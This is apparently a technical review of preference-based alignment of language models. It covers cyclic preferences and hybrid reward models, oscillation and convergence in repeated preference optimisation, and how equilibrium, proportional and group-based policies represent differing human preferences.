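The table compares preference models trained on the same 80,000 comparisons and built on Google's Gemma 2B or Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. It shows each model's average accuracy over the six parts of RewardBench 2, a benchmark where a model usually has to pick the best of four responses.

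| Preference model | Gemma 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry score | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General Preference Model, 2 numbers | 55.32% | 70.08% |
| General Preference Model, 4 numbers | 56.40% | 69.69% |
| Hybrid, score and 2 numbers | 57.63% | 70.95% |
| Hybrid, score and 4 numbers | 57.12% | 70.67% |
| Hybrid, score and 2 numbers, no gate | 56.49% | 70.55% |

The hybrid model did best at both sizes, but its lead over the next-best model was small, at 1.23 points on Gemma 2B and 0.85 on Llama 3.1 8B. By a rough calculation, the sampling error of each Gemma average is about 1.3 points, though the error of a difference between two models tested on the same prompts is probably smaller.

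Better handling of ties explains only part of the gain. Huang and colleagues emphasise the hybrid model's results on the part of RewardBench 2 that tests whether a model can accept several equally correct answers without preferring a wrong one. On Gemma 2B, the hybrid model scored 39.22% there, against 37.25% for both Bradley-Terry and the four-number General Preference Model. The difference is two prompts out of 102, which contributes about 0.3 of the 1.23 points. The largest gains over the General Preference Model were in factual accuracy and staying on topic, where cycles have no obvious role.

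The gate's extra flexibility is a more likely source of the hybrid model's accuracy gain. Without the gate, the model's accuracy on Gemma 2B fell to 56.49%, almost the same as the General Preference Model's 56.40%. But the gate doesn't always help. Removing it from the version with four-number vectors on Llama 3.1 8B raised accuracy by 0.37 points. A fairer test of cycles would give an ordinary reward model a similar number of extra parameters.

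The second term may not be mainly cyclic. It would be purely cyclic if the responses' vectors averaged to zero, but in the Gemma model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), so they bunch towards one side of the circle, where the sine formula can act as a second score. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this term may capture some of the ordinary ranking. Giving the term four numbers instead of two should also have raised accuracy if the data contained complicated cycles, but accuracy fell slightly at both sizes.

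RewardBench 2 is also a poor test of whether a model has learned real cycles. When one of the four responses is correct and the others are wrong, a single score per response is enough to show that the correct one beats the rest. A cycle among the three wrong responses would not change the result. As with the human votes from Chatbot Arena, there is no clear sign that allowing cycles improves predictions. A direct test would use verdicts on all three pairs in each trio of responses and check whether the model correctly predicted the cyclic trios on new prompts.

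Huang and colleagues also used the hybrid model to train policies, and got their best results by giving the cyclic term less weight. In training round t, they multiplied the score difference by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic term by 1 − 1/√t. Over the first three rounds, the cyclic term's weight rose from 0 to 0.29 to 0.42, while the score's weight fell from 2 to 1.58. With the Gemma preference model, the final policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 44.75% under this schedule, compared with 43.00% when both terms had full weight throughout.

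## Whether cycles stop a single policy from settling

People's votes and AI judges' verdicts show little sign of large preference cycles. If one exists, an equilibrium policy would handle it as well as any policy can, but training might never reach that policy. Under the simplest update rule, the model keeps moving from one response to the next. Several newer rules have been proved to settle, at least on small games, and they need only one model plus one or two stored copies.

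### A worked oscillation

In the earlier 80–20 cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the equilibrium is to give each response a third of the time. If a model starts by giving A 50% of the time and B and C 25% each, then against this mixture A wins 50% of comparisons, B wins 42.5% and C wins 57.5%. The multiplicative update multiplies each response's probability by exp(η × win rate). With η = 2, these factors are 2.72 for A, 2.34 for B and 3.16 for C, and after rescaling the probabilities are 50%, 21% and 29%.

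The table shows what happens when the model repeats this update.

| Updates | A | B | C | Favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% | A |
| 5 | 31% | 18% | 52% | C |
| 10 | 12% | 44% | 43% | B |
| 15 | 27% | 61% | 11% | B |
| 20 | 71% | 18% | 11% | A |
| 25 | 43% | 4% | 53% | C |
| 30 | 6% | 16% | 79% | C |
| 35 | 2% | 73% | 24% | B |
| 40 | 18% | 79% | 2% | B |

The favourite moves from A to C to B and back to A, each time to the response that beats the previous favourite. The swings also get wider, with C peaking at 57% the first time and 81% the second. Near the equilibrium, each update increases the model's distance from it by about 6%. Smaller steps slow this down but don't reverse it.

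A developer who stopped after 20 updates would release a model that mostly gives A, and a rival that always gives C would beat it 66% of the time. After 40 updates, the model would mostly give B, and a rival that always gives A would beat it 73% of the time.

The average of all the policies is much steadier. The first 20 policies average 32% A, 37% B and 31% C, and the first 40 average 28% A, 35% B and 36% C. No rival beats the average of the first 40 more than 52% of the time. By a rough calculation, the averages would be within two percentage points of one third after 1,000 updates, although by then the model would give almost only one response for about 55 updates at a stretch.

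### The average is a hidden population

Researchers call these two outcomes average-iterate convergence, where the average of the policies approaches an equilibrium, and last-iterate convergence, where the policies themselves do. Self-play preference optimisation (SPO) guarantees only average-iterate convergence.

To use the average policy, a developer would have to keep every past model and pick one at random to write each response. These models would form a population, much like the leagues of past opponents in game-playing AI, except that the old models would answer users. Averaging the models' internal weights would not have the same effect, because the resulting network doesn't produce the average of their probabilities.

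Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, object to the storage and computing needed for averaging past versions of a model. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 1,000 past versions would need 16 terabytes. The versions would also have to be ready to respond at any time. In the first version of *COMAL*, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) write that, to their knowledge, nobody has run such an average of language models. A developer could instead train one new model to imitate responses drawn from all the old ones, but that adds another training stage with its own errors.

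### When repeated preference optimisation oscillates

The worked example is a special case of a more general result. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study repeated rounds of identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that doesn't assume Bradley-Terry preferences. In each round, the current model helps to generate the responses that judges compare, and it may also become the reference policy for the next round. If each round finds the exact solution, the new policy is proportional to

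π_t^α × π_ref^(1−α) × exp(η × win rate against μ_t).

Here π_t is the current policy and π_ref is a fixed reference policy. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how closely the reference used in the update follows π_t rather than π_ref. The comparison responses come from μ_t, which draws a fraction λ from the current policy ("on-policy" data) and the rest from a fixed source. When α and λ both equal 1, this is the update in the table.

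Chen and colleagues then consider an even cycle of three responses, where each majority exceeds one half by a margin a. The fixed reference and the fixed source both give each response a third of the time. They prove that the policy oscillates without settling, from any nearby starting point other than the equilibrium itself, if

α² + a²η²λ²/3 > 1.

If the reference fully follows the model (α = 1), any on-policy data make the policy unstable, however small the cycle, but the policy moves around a small cycle slowly. Near the equilibrium, one lap takes roughly 11/(aη) rounds when α and λ are 1. With η = 2, a lap takes about 18 rounds for an 80–20 cycle and 110 for a 55–45 cycle. A run of a few rounds would cover only a small part of the 110-round lap, and the movement would look like ordinary drift.

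They also prove that the policy settles, for any preferences and any starting point, if

α + (ηλ/2) × ‖P − ½‖ < 1,

where P is the table of preference probabilities and ‖P − ½‖ measures how strongly the table as a whole departs from 50–50. For the 80–20 cycle this measure is 0.52. With η = 2 and only on-policy data, the policy is certain to settle if α is below 0.48, and it is unstable if α is above 0.94.

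These conditions suggest two ways to stabilise training. The first is to weaken each update or use less on-policy data. In the example, taking half of the responses from the fixed source raises the safe limit for α from 0.48 to 0.74. The second is to anchor the model more strongly to a fixed reference by lowering α. With α at 0.9, the distance from equilibrium shrinks by about 4% per round instead of growing by 6%.

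To test the theory, the researchers built preference tables from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored responses on several qualities. For each pair in a set of four responses, the researchers picked one quality at random and turned the difference in scores into a preference probability. This gave 118 tables with cycles and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. In simulations of 3,000 rounds, the policies on the cyclic tables swung more on average when α or ηλ was larger, though the amount varied a lot between tables.

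The cycles in this experiment came partly from switching qualities between pairs, so the figure of 118 can't be used to estimate how common they are. Each "policy" was a list of four probabilities, not a language model. On the transitive tables, high values of α and ηλ pushed the policy towards always giving the top response, so a loss of variety in a model's responses over several rounds isn't a sign of cycling.

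### What the anchor costs

An anchor stops the oscillation but usually changes where training settles. It didn't in the three-response proof because the reference was already the equilibrium. Suppose instead that the reference gives A 50% of the time and B and C 25% each, and that the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1. Training then settles at about 37% A, 26% B and 37% C, which is the regularised equilibrium, the solution of the game with KL penalties. A rival that always gives C beats this policy 53% of the time.

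Whether three percentage points matter depends on why the developer wants to anchor the policy to the reference model. If the reference model writes good text and the judge has faults that training could exploit, some anchoring is useful in itself. But a proof that training reaches the regularised equilibrium does not rule out a rival that beats the trained policy more than half the time.

### Methods that settle with one model

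Four methods have proofs that the last model approaches an equilibrium.

| Method | What stops the rotation | Where the last model ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO) | An anchor that moves at intervals | True equilibrium |
| COMAL | A reference that resets after each solved game | True equilibrium |
| Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO) | A look one step ahead | Regularised equilibrium, or close to the true one if the pull is weak |
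| Proximal-point method (Nash Prox) | A second anchor that trails the model | Regularised equilibrium |

MPO pulls each update towards a stored policy that Wang and colleagues call the magnet. While the magnet stays fixed, the model's distance from the regularised equilibrium shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step. The magnet then moves to the model's new position, and the process repeats. Each new regularised equilibrium is closer to a true one than the last, and the sequence converges to a true equilibrium. In practice, the developer can't tell exactly when the model has reached each intermediate equilibrium, so they move the magnet after a fixed number of steps. The method needs only one stored model besides the one in training.

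COMAL uses the same idea and can run on top of existing training methods. The final version of the paper, *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026), proves that the policy's KL divergence from the equilibrium never increases from one reset to the next, even though the pull never weakens. It also proves convergence when training solves each intermediate game only approximately.

The main theorem assumes an equilibrium that gives some probability to every response the initial model can produce. This is unrealistic for a language model, which gives at least a tiny probability to almost any string of text. In such an equilibrium, every response, even nonsense, would have to be preferred half the time over responses drawn from the equilibrium. The assumption may not be essential, since Wang and colleagues state a similar theorem without it.

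*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) does not need a moving anchor. Each update takes a trial step, then returns to the original policy and takes the real step using win rates measured against the trial policy. In the worked example without a KL penalty, the trial step goes from 50% A, 25% B and 25% C to 50%, 21% and 29%. Because the trial policy gives C more often than the original did, B does better against it and A does worse. The real step therefore ends at 48%, 22% and 30%, slightly closer to the equilibrium than the starting point. Near the equilibrium, each update reduces the distance by about 5%, and after 40 updates all three shares would be within about two points of one third.

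With a KL penalty, EGPO approaches the regularised equilibrium at a constant rate. With a weak enough penalty, it comes within ε of the true equilibrium after a number of updates roughly proportional to 1/ε. But the proof requires η to be below 1/(2n), where n is the number of possible responses. This bound is about one sixth for three responses and practically zero for a language model.

*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies a related update that reuses information from the previous step instead of taking a separate trial step. After some initial oscillation, it approaches the true equilibrium at a constant rate without an anchor. This proof also assumes an equilibrium that includes every response. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues,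 2026) proves last-iterate convergence for a family of similar updates in harmonic games, a class that includes rock-paper-scissors, with any number of players.

Most of these proofs treat each response's probability as a separate number that training can adjust freely, but in a neural network, changing one probability changes others. In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) instead analyse training on the network's parameters, under assumptions about how smoothly the policy changes with the parameters. For simple self-play, their proof requires a strong enough KL penalty, and they don't know whether this condition is necessary.

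Their remedy is to pull the model towards two policies at once, the fixed reference and a recent version of the model. The second pull steadies each stage of training without changing the policy that training moves towards. In the practical version, Nash Prox, the second policy is a moving average of the model's parameters, so it lags behind the model. It requires one extra network and is different from the average policy described earlier.

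### Tests on small games

The clearest evidence of cycling, and of methods that prevent it, comes from games with only a few responses. Liu and colleagues used three responses, where B beats A with 90% of the votes, C beats B with 90%, and A beats C with 80%. The equilibrium policy chooses A, B and C with probabilities 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. Repeated rounds of DPO, IPO and SPPO all cycled. Iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO), which keeps a fixed reference, settled away from the equilibrium, and only COMAL reached it.

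The policy changed most from round to round under DPO. According to the 2024 version, this happened because each round trained the policy to give almost only one response, another response then beat it in new comparisons, and the next round switched the policy to that one.

Tiapkin and colleagues tested small neural networks on artificial games in which the preferences changed with the context. Nash Prox got closest to the regularised equilibrium. Online DPO diverged, and with every other method the distance from equilibrium sometimes rose during training. EGPO's look-ahead, which works well when training can adjust each probability directly, was not enough to make the networks' training stable.

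### Results on language models

All four methods also improved language models in experiments. These results are weaker evidence about cycles because none of the experiments tested whether the judge's preferences on individual prompts were cyclic.

Wang and colleagues first trained Gemma-2B to give safer answers. On one set of prompts, three rounds of MPO lowered its score from a harm-scoring model from 6.37 to −11.38, where lower is safer. GPT-4o preferred the final model's answers 79.5% of the time and the starting model's 9.6%; the rest were ties. Keeping the reference fixed gave worse results, as the theory predicts. But they chose safety because it is a single, well-defined quality, which makes cycles less likely. On general abilities, four rounds raised Llama-3-8B's average over six benchmarks only from 33.2 to 34.0.

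Zhou and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B for ten passes through a safety dataset and compared the two best checkpoints from each method. The judge used in training preferred answers from EGPO's checkpoints to the reference model's 77% of the time, to those from Nash-MD's checkpoints 53% to 56% of the time, and to those from MPO's 51% to 53% of the time.

Tiapkin and colleagues tested Nash Prox on Gemma-3-4B, using a separate, larger model as the judge. Nash Prox had a win rate of 53.4% against online DPO and 56.3% against online IPO, with a margin of error of 1.7 points. They left out Nash-MD and EGPO because each configuration would have taken about 1,000 GPU hours.

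The longest runs are in COMAL, where Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B for 18 rounds, resetting the reference policy every six. Under the judge used in training, COMAL's final Llama model had a win rate of at least 60.2% against every other method's, and its final Qwen model had one of at least 56.9%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the advantage mostly disappeared. On Arena-Hard, repeated IPO scored higher than COMAL with both models (43.8 against 41.3 for Llama, and 64.5 against 63.0 for Qwen).

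COMAL's advantage can't have come from handling cycles among responses, because its judge's preferences contained none. The researchers wanted a judge with varied preferences, so they averaged the probabilities from two Bradley-Terry reward models. If the two models' score gaps between a pair of responses are d₁ and d₂, the average probability exceeds one half when σ(d₁) + σ(d₂) > 1, which happens exactly when d₁ + d₂ > 0. The response with the higher total score is always the majority winner, so the preferences follow a ranking, even though no single Bradley-Terry model can reproduce all the probabilities.

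The settings were also far from those in the proofs. COMAL's intermediate step is guaranteed to converge only for very small η, about 0.001 with the penalty used in the first six rounds, but the experiments used 500. An exact update of that size would make the model give one response almost every time. Real training stops long before that because, as Zhou and colleagues note, only a few gradient steps are practical on each round's problem. We therefore can't tell from the theory whether such a run would oscillate on a judge that did have cycles.

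### Has a real training run cycled?

No published language-model training run seems to have cycled because of cyclic preferences. In the closest case with a neural network, Swamy and colleagues' simulated robot kept moving around a circle because the researchers had built that circle into its judge.

Some language-model runs have become unstable for reasons other than cycles. In the Llama experiment, repeated IPO and INPO got rapidly worse in the seventh round. The judge's preferences had no cycles, so cycles can't explain this. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model had already been trained so much that further changes were delicate. Qwen2.5-7B, which had only imitation training beforehand, stayed stable with the same methods.

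The 2024 version reports training Qwen2-1.5B for up to 42 rounds with a judge that compares responses directly and could therefore have cyclic preferences. Repeated IPO improved quickly at first, then fell behind the other methods while its answers became much longer. INPO declined after about 30 rounds. The growing length suggests the model was exploiting a weakness in the judge. A cycle is also possible, but the published curves show only average win rates against a fixed set of checkpoints, and these can fall for either reason.

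Zhou and colleagues describe their judge as non-transitive because MPO beat Nash-MD directly but did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference model. But all three results fit a ranking with MPO first, Nash-MD second and the reference model last. The published comparisons between different methods' checkpoints also all fit one ranking, with EGPO at the top.

To detect a cycle, developers would need to save checkpoints at regular intervals and compare every pair on the same prompts. In the worked example, the policy after 30 updates beats the one after 20 with 60% of the votes, and the policy after 40 beats the one after 30 with 64%. But the policy after 20 updates beats the one after 40, also with 64%. If developers compared each checkpoint only with the previous one, they would see steady progress and miss the cycle.

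Developers should also log results for each prompt, because cycles on different prompts could run in different directions or at different speeds and partly cancel in an overall win rate. For a few hundred prompts, they could keep a fixed list of varied responses and record the probability each checkpoint assigns to each response. In a cycle, the most probable response would change in the order that the judge's preferences predict, and earlier ones would return to the top. If the model were exploiting the judge, its answers would more likely keep changing in one direction, such as getting longer, and a second judge or a group of people would prefer the earlier checkpoints. Repeating the run with a different random seed would help rule out chance.

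Such a log is practical to collect with an AI judge. Comparing every pair of 18 checkpoints on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts takes about 123,000 verdicts, or twice that if the judge sees each pair of responses in both orders.

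## Whether a population would represent people more faithfully

If training settles on an equilibrium policy, no rival can beat that policy in a majority vote. But a policy can meet this standard and still ignore many of the people it serves, because faithful representation can mean at least three things:

- Majority rule: the model gives the answers that majorities prefer.
- Proportionality: each view gets a share of the model's answers that matches the share of people who hold it.
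- Personal fit: each person gets an answer that suits them.

These aims conflict even when there is no cycle. Suppose 55% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the other 45% prefer B. Two answers can't form a cycle, so the equilibrium policy always gives A. The table shows how often people would get the answer they prefer under each aim.

| What the model does | The 55% | The 45% | Everyone |
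|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives A | 100% | 0% | 55% |
| Gives A 55% of the time and B 45% | 55% | 45% | 50.5% |
| Gives each person their preferred answer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Proportionality satisfies slightly fewer people than majority rule, but it preserves the minority's view. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) objects that reward training and equilibrium training both give everything to the larger side, however narrow its lead. How serious this is depends on the question. Giving each opinion on a political issue a proportional share of the answers seems reasonable, but if 45% of people believe something false about sprained ankles, a proportional model would repeat the mistake in 45% of its answers.

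A KL penalty leaves the minority's answer some probability, but not reliably in proportion to the minority's size. If the reference policy gives A and B equally often, reward training with β = 1 happens to produce 55% A and 45% B. With β = 0.1, A's share rises to 88%. Developers usually choose β to keep training stable and the text fluent, not to represent minorities.

### What a cycle changes

An equilibrium policy mixes its answers only when no answer beats all the others, so disagreement alone isn't enough. Even a policy that mixes may leave out views that many people hold. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, an equilibrium policy never gives an answer from outside the top cycle.

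Suppose a quarter of people share Ana's ranking of the three ankle answers, a quarter share Ben's and a quarter share Chloe's. The remaining quarter prefer a fourth answer, which recommends a herbal remedy, and are evenly split among the other three. Everyone else ranks the herbal answer last. A, B and C still form a cycle, in which each now beats the next with 62.5% of the votes, and each beats the herbal answer with 75%. The equilibrium policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each and never gives the herbal answer, even though as many people rank it first as rank A, B or C first.

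An answer inside the top cycle can also get nothing. If the top cycle has exactly three answers, Liu and colleagues show that all three get some probability, but they give an example with four in which one gets none. Rankings of the ankle answers can reproduce it. Replace the herbal remedy with D, which advises a visit to a physiotherapist, and suppose three equal groups have these rankings:

- Ana's group: A, B, C, D
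- Ben's group: B, C, D, A
- Chloe's group: D, C, A, B

Every majority is two to one. A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, so all four answers are in the top cycle. But D loses to B and C, so it wins only 44% of comparisons with an equal mixture of the other three. The equilibrium policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each. Chloe's group never gets its favourite, D, and a third of the answers are C, which is nobody's first choice.

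The guarantee that the policy stays inside the top cycle also depends on the preference model. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider training on a function of the true preference probabilities. Such a function could represent a preference model's systematic errors. To find a Condorcet winner, the function only has to put each majority on the correct side of its value for a tie. To keep the policy inside the top cycle, a continuous function must also treat the two sides of each comparison symmetrically, which in practice means that the probability that y beats y′ and the probability that y′ beats y must add up to one.

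Several preference models in use, including the one Munos and colleagues trained, do not guarantee that two answers' chances of beating each other add up to 100%. Suppose three answers form a cycle, and the model gives the winner of each pair a 60% chance of winning but gives the loser only 20% when it reads the pair in the other order. A fourth answer loses to all three, with a 45% chance against each. Always giving the fourth answer then has a worst result of 45%, while any mixture of the three gets only 43% against an equal mixture of them (the average of 60%, 20% and 50%). Training would therefore choose the fourth answer, even though it loses to each of the others. A developer can prevent this by running the preference model in both orders and averaging the results.

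### Why proportional shares are hard to learn

Votes on pairs of answers don't contain enough information for exact proportionality. In the physiotherapist example, suppose Ana's group ranks the answers A, B, D, C instead, and Chloe's group ranks them C, D, A, B. The two groups have switched their votes between C and D in opposite directions, so every pairwise result stays the same. But C is now the favourite of a third of people, and D is nobody's favourite. The equilibrium policy hasn't changed, but it is now exactly proportional.

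A developer who sees only the pairwise votes can't tell which of these populations produced them. Kim and colleagues conclude that no method using only such votes can always make each answer's share match the share of people who rank it first. They aim instead to guarantee each group some fraction of its proportional share. To do this, they work out which first-choice shares are compatible with the votes and choose a policy close to them.

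A simple version of this idea works in the example. Anyone who ranks an answer first votes for it in every contest, so its share of first choices can't exceed its lowest share of the votes. That lowest share is one third for each of the four answers, so at most a third of people can rank any one answer first. A policy that gives each answer a quarter of the time therefore gives every group's favourite at least three quarters of its proportional share, whichever population produced the votes.

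Kim and colleagues also want to limit what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. Under their rule, a group's size limits how often it can get the model to give the group's favourite answer, and only a group that includes everyone can get the same answer every time. They provide a setting that moves the policy gradually from proportional shares towards the Condorcet winner.

It would be simpler to ask people for their favourite response, as the Community Alignment dataset does, because the answers measure first-choice shares directly.

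Changing the payoffs in equilibrium training doesn't solve the problem either. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth function of the preference probabilities can make the equilibrium match every possible set of shares if the function uses only the ratio between two responses' shares and doesn't change with the number of responses. A payoff that depends on the number of possible responses can work, but for a language model this number is enormous and unknown. The limit applies to equilibrium training, not to single models in general, since Shi and colleagues cite a modified form of RLHF that does match the shares when preferences fit Bradley-Terry.

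### How strongly people feel

Majority votes and first choices both leave out how much an answer matters to each person. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much less satisfied people can be as a result. They assume that each person gives every answer a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses according to Bradley-Terry, with log-odds equal to β times the difference between the two answers' utilities. Here β measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more, and is not the KL penalty. The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any single policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, people could have been twice as satisfied on average.

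For equilibrium training, the worst case is exactly

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

When there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee lower distortion from one comparison per person. For reward training without a KL limit, Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion is at most the square of this number. The distortion is also always higher than the equilibrium figure, and is at least about β when β is large.

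| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 0.2 more | Equilibrium training, worst case | Reward training, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 73% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 88% | 5.0 | 25 |

The guarantee gets weaker as people choose more reliably, because someone who always picks the better answer reveals nothing about how much better it is. With β = 5, suppose 10% of people give one answer a utility of 1 and every other answer 0, while the remaining 90% give that answer 0 and every other answer 0.044. Every pairwise vote is then 50–50, because the minority's strong preference balances the majority's weak one. The minority's answer has an average utility of 0.1, about 2.5 times that of any other, but the votes don't distinguish it from the rest.

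When a KL limit keeps the policy near the reference, reward training can do far worse, with a distortion that grows exponentially in β. Suppose β = 5 and there are three answers, X, Y and Z. 97.5% of people give them utilities of 0.2, 0 and 1, while the other 2.5% care only about Y and give it 1. Almost every comparison that judges see involves Z, which the reference policy hardly ever produces. X and Y both nearly always lose to Z, but Y wins slightly more often (3.1% against 3.0%) because the 2.5% strongly prefer it. A reward model therefore scores Y above X. Since the KL limit prevents the policy from giving Z often, reward training chooses Y over X, even though Y's average utility is 0.025 and X's is 0.195. Equilibrium training compares X and Y directly and chooses X.

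These are worst cases, and reward training can serve minorities better on other votes. Halpern and colleagues point out that the Borda score favours answers acceptable to nearly everyone over answers with narrower majority support. Suppose 55% of people rank four answers A, M, K, L, and 45% rank them M, K, L, A. A beats every other answer with 55% of the vote, so the equilibrium policy always gives A, although 45% of people rank it last. If judges see all pairs equally often, a reward model scores M highest, which everyone ranks first or second. The usual complaint about the Borda score is that it rewards blandness.

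All of these comparisons assume that everyone's answers are drawn with the same fixed probabilities. With the 55–45 split, no such policy can give more than 55% of people the answer they prefer, so any large improvement requires different probabilities for different people.

### Populations that produce one model

Some methods with "multiplayer" or "population" in their names don't produce a set of different policies. In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe a game in which several policies are trained at once, each to produce responses that people prefer to those of all the others. They argue that a game with many players models varied judges and criteria better than a two-player game. But the game treats every player alike, so all the policies are identical in the equilibrium they describe.

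The practical version trains one model, and its opponents are its own earlier versions. Each round adjusts how much more likely the model is to give the preferred response than the rejected one. It measures this change against a weighted combination of several past versions, where DPO uses only a fixed reference. Wu and colleagues expect this to prevent abrupt changes and overfitting to the latest version. They ran three rounds on Gemma-2-9B and used GPT-5-mini as the judge for the final tests:

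| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.15% | 44.97% | 6.49 |
| DPO | 54.35% | 45.63% | 6.87 |
| SPPO | 55.97% | 43.89% | 6.86 |
| INPO | 56.09% | 48.03% | 6.95 |
| Multiplayer method | 57.27% | 52.26% | 7.03 |

The multiplayer method came first on all three tests. Its lead over INPO on AlpacaEval is smaller than the usual sampling error for 805 prompts, but its lead on Arena-Hard is larger. It also had the highest average on mathematics and coding, at 48.10 against 47.33 for SPPO. That lead comes entirely from a 30-question mathematics contest, on which it got one answer right (3.33%) and every other method got none.

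None of this shows that the trained model represents people better. The preferences used in training came from a reward model, so they contained neither cycles nor disagreement between groups. The final judge was also an AI model, and some of its verdicts are hard to believe. On Arena-Hard, it gave the trained 9-billion-parameter model 52.26% and GPT-5 41.42%. This probably reflects the judge's bias toward certain styles, though Wu and colleagues present it as a surprising success.

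The comparison with INPO is the closest test of extra opponents, because INPO already uses two, the current model and the reference. But the table compares complete methods, and Wu and colleagues report that careful tuning was critical and that the best settings changed from round to round. The gain could therefore come from the additional opponents, the tuning or other differences in the training objective.

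In *EGGROLL-IPO*, Lamerton, Sarkar and colleagues propose bringing more people into training. They object that AI companies write their models' principles themselves instead of taking them from the people who use the models. In their scheme, many workers contribute computing power, prompts and preferences to train one shared model.

The scheme relies on EGGROLL, a form of evolution strategies. This method makes many slightly altered copies of a model, scores each one, and moves the model towards the alterations that scored well. Ordinary training across many machines requires them to exchange large arrays of numbers, but here each machine sends only one score. The machines can therefore score responses by different standards without sharing those standards.

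If the workers report only +1 or −1 for each comparison, training favours responses with high Borda scores. Lamerton and colleagues instead use a version of the IPO loss that aims at the equilibrium policy. They report that it did better than the +1/−1 scores in three controlled experiments, one of which used cyclic preferences. Both versions used EGGROLL, so the experiments test the effect of the loss, not the benefit of having many contributors.

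The choice of target also limits what contributors get in return. If they split 55–45 between two answers, the minority would help train a model that never gives the answer they prefer.

A population of altered copies can also require a lot of computation. In a pretraining experiment in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), which describes EGGROLL, the largest population had 1,048,576 members and took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as ordinary training. How EGGROLL uses its computing time also affects the result. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) compares it with a variant that evaluates one altered copy in each direction instead of two. With equal running time, the variant did significantly better in nine of fourteen language-model tests after correction for multiple testing, and the original did significantly better in none.

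### Different answers for different groups

Developers can fit responses to users either by training separate models for different groups or by training one model that takes the user's group into account. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, study the second option. They note that chatbots with user accounts already have custom instructions, settings and memories of past conversations.

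If everyone belonged to exactly one group, a developer could find an equilibrium policy for each group separately. But a user can be a parent, a beginner and a home worker at once. Treating every combination as its own group could require up to 2^K policies for K groups, each with little data. The method from Brodkey and colleagues keeps one set of response probabilities per group and blends the sets for all the groups a user belongs to. After each comparison, it updates the probabilities for every group the voter belongs to.

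They prove that, within every group, no fixed policy is preferred to the result by more than a small margin. This margin is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons from that group. Getting the same guarantee for a group that makes up 1% of users therefore takes about a hundred times as much total data as getting it for the whole population. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer and the KL limit allows the policy to give it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1.

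The researchers tested the method on two sets of ratings. In the first, 3,369 people had rated four coffees. In the second, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 people who differed in age, education and taste in writing. Each person in the training data supplied one simulated comparison, and they used other people's ratings to measure how satisfied each group would be. The table shows the average distortion for the worst-served group, measured against the best fixed policy for that group.

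| Policy | Coffees | Sky answers |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on the user's groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same algorithm, one policy for everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Standard equilibrium policy | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Untrained, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

The first two rows use the same algorithm and the same number of comparisons, so extra data can't explain the difference. The algorithm chose which pairs to compare, so the two versions may have learned from different pairs. But the group-based policy also did better in another test, where both versions learned from identical comparisons with some random noise.

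This test comes closest to isolating the benefit of giving different groups different answers, though its policies were lists of four or six probabilities, not language models. Brodkey and colleagues also chose some of the groups because their preferences differed from the average, which makes a benefit more likely. With the coffees, serving all four equally often did nearly as well for the worst-off group as the group-based policy did.

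The final policy is the average of all the policies from training, so applying the method to a language model would raise the storage problem described earlier.

Groups also have to be based on what people disagree about. If Ana, Ben and Chloe are the same age and have similar jobs, a policy that receives only these facts has to treat them alike, and their votes still form a cycle. If it receives information about who wants a short answer, who wants a full explanation and who wants to see a doctor, each group is unanimous and the cycle disappears.

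### Whether several models add anything

The approaches differ in what users have access to after training:

| Approach | Several versions during training | What the developer deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplayer method | Past versions of one model | One model |
| EGGROLL-IPO | Altered copies, scored by different workers | One shared model |
| Group-based policy | One set of probabilities per group | One policy that varies with the user |
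| Separate models | One model per group | All the models |

In principle, a single model that is given each user's group can produce the same answers as a set of separate models, because its response probabilities can depend on the group. Separate models may still have practical advantages. Users could choose one without revealing anything else about themselves, and different organisations could decide how each should behave. But a single model with a menu of settings would offer much of the same choice, and it could learn what the groups have in common from everyone's data.

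No published study seems to compare separately trained language models with one adaptable model, using the same data and computing power. In such a study, people from known groups would compare AI responses, and their choices would be used to train three systems: one model for everyone, one that receives the user's group as an input, and one per group. Each system would get the same total computing budget, and new people from each group would judge the answers.

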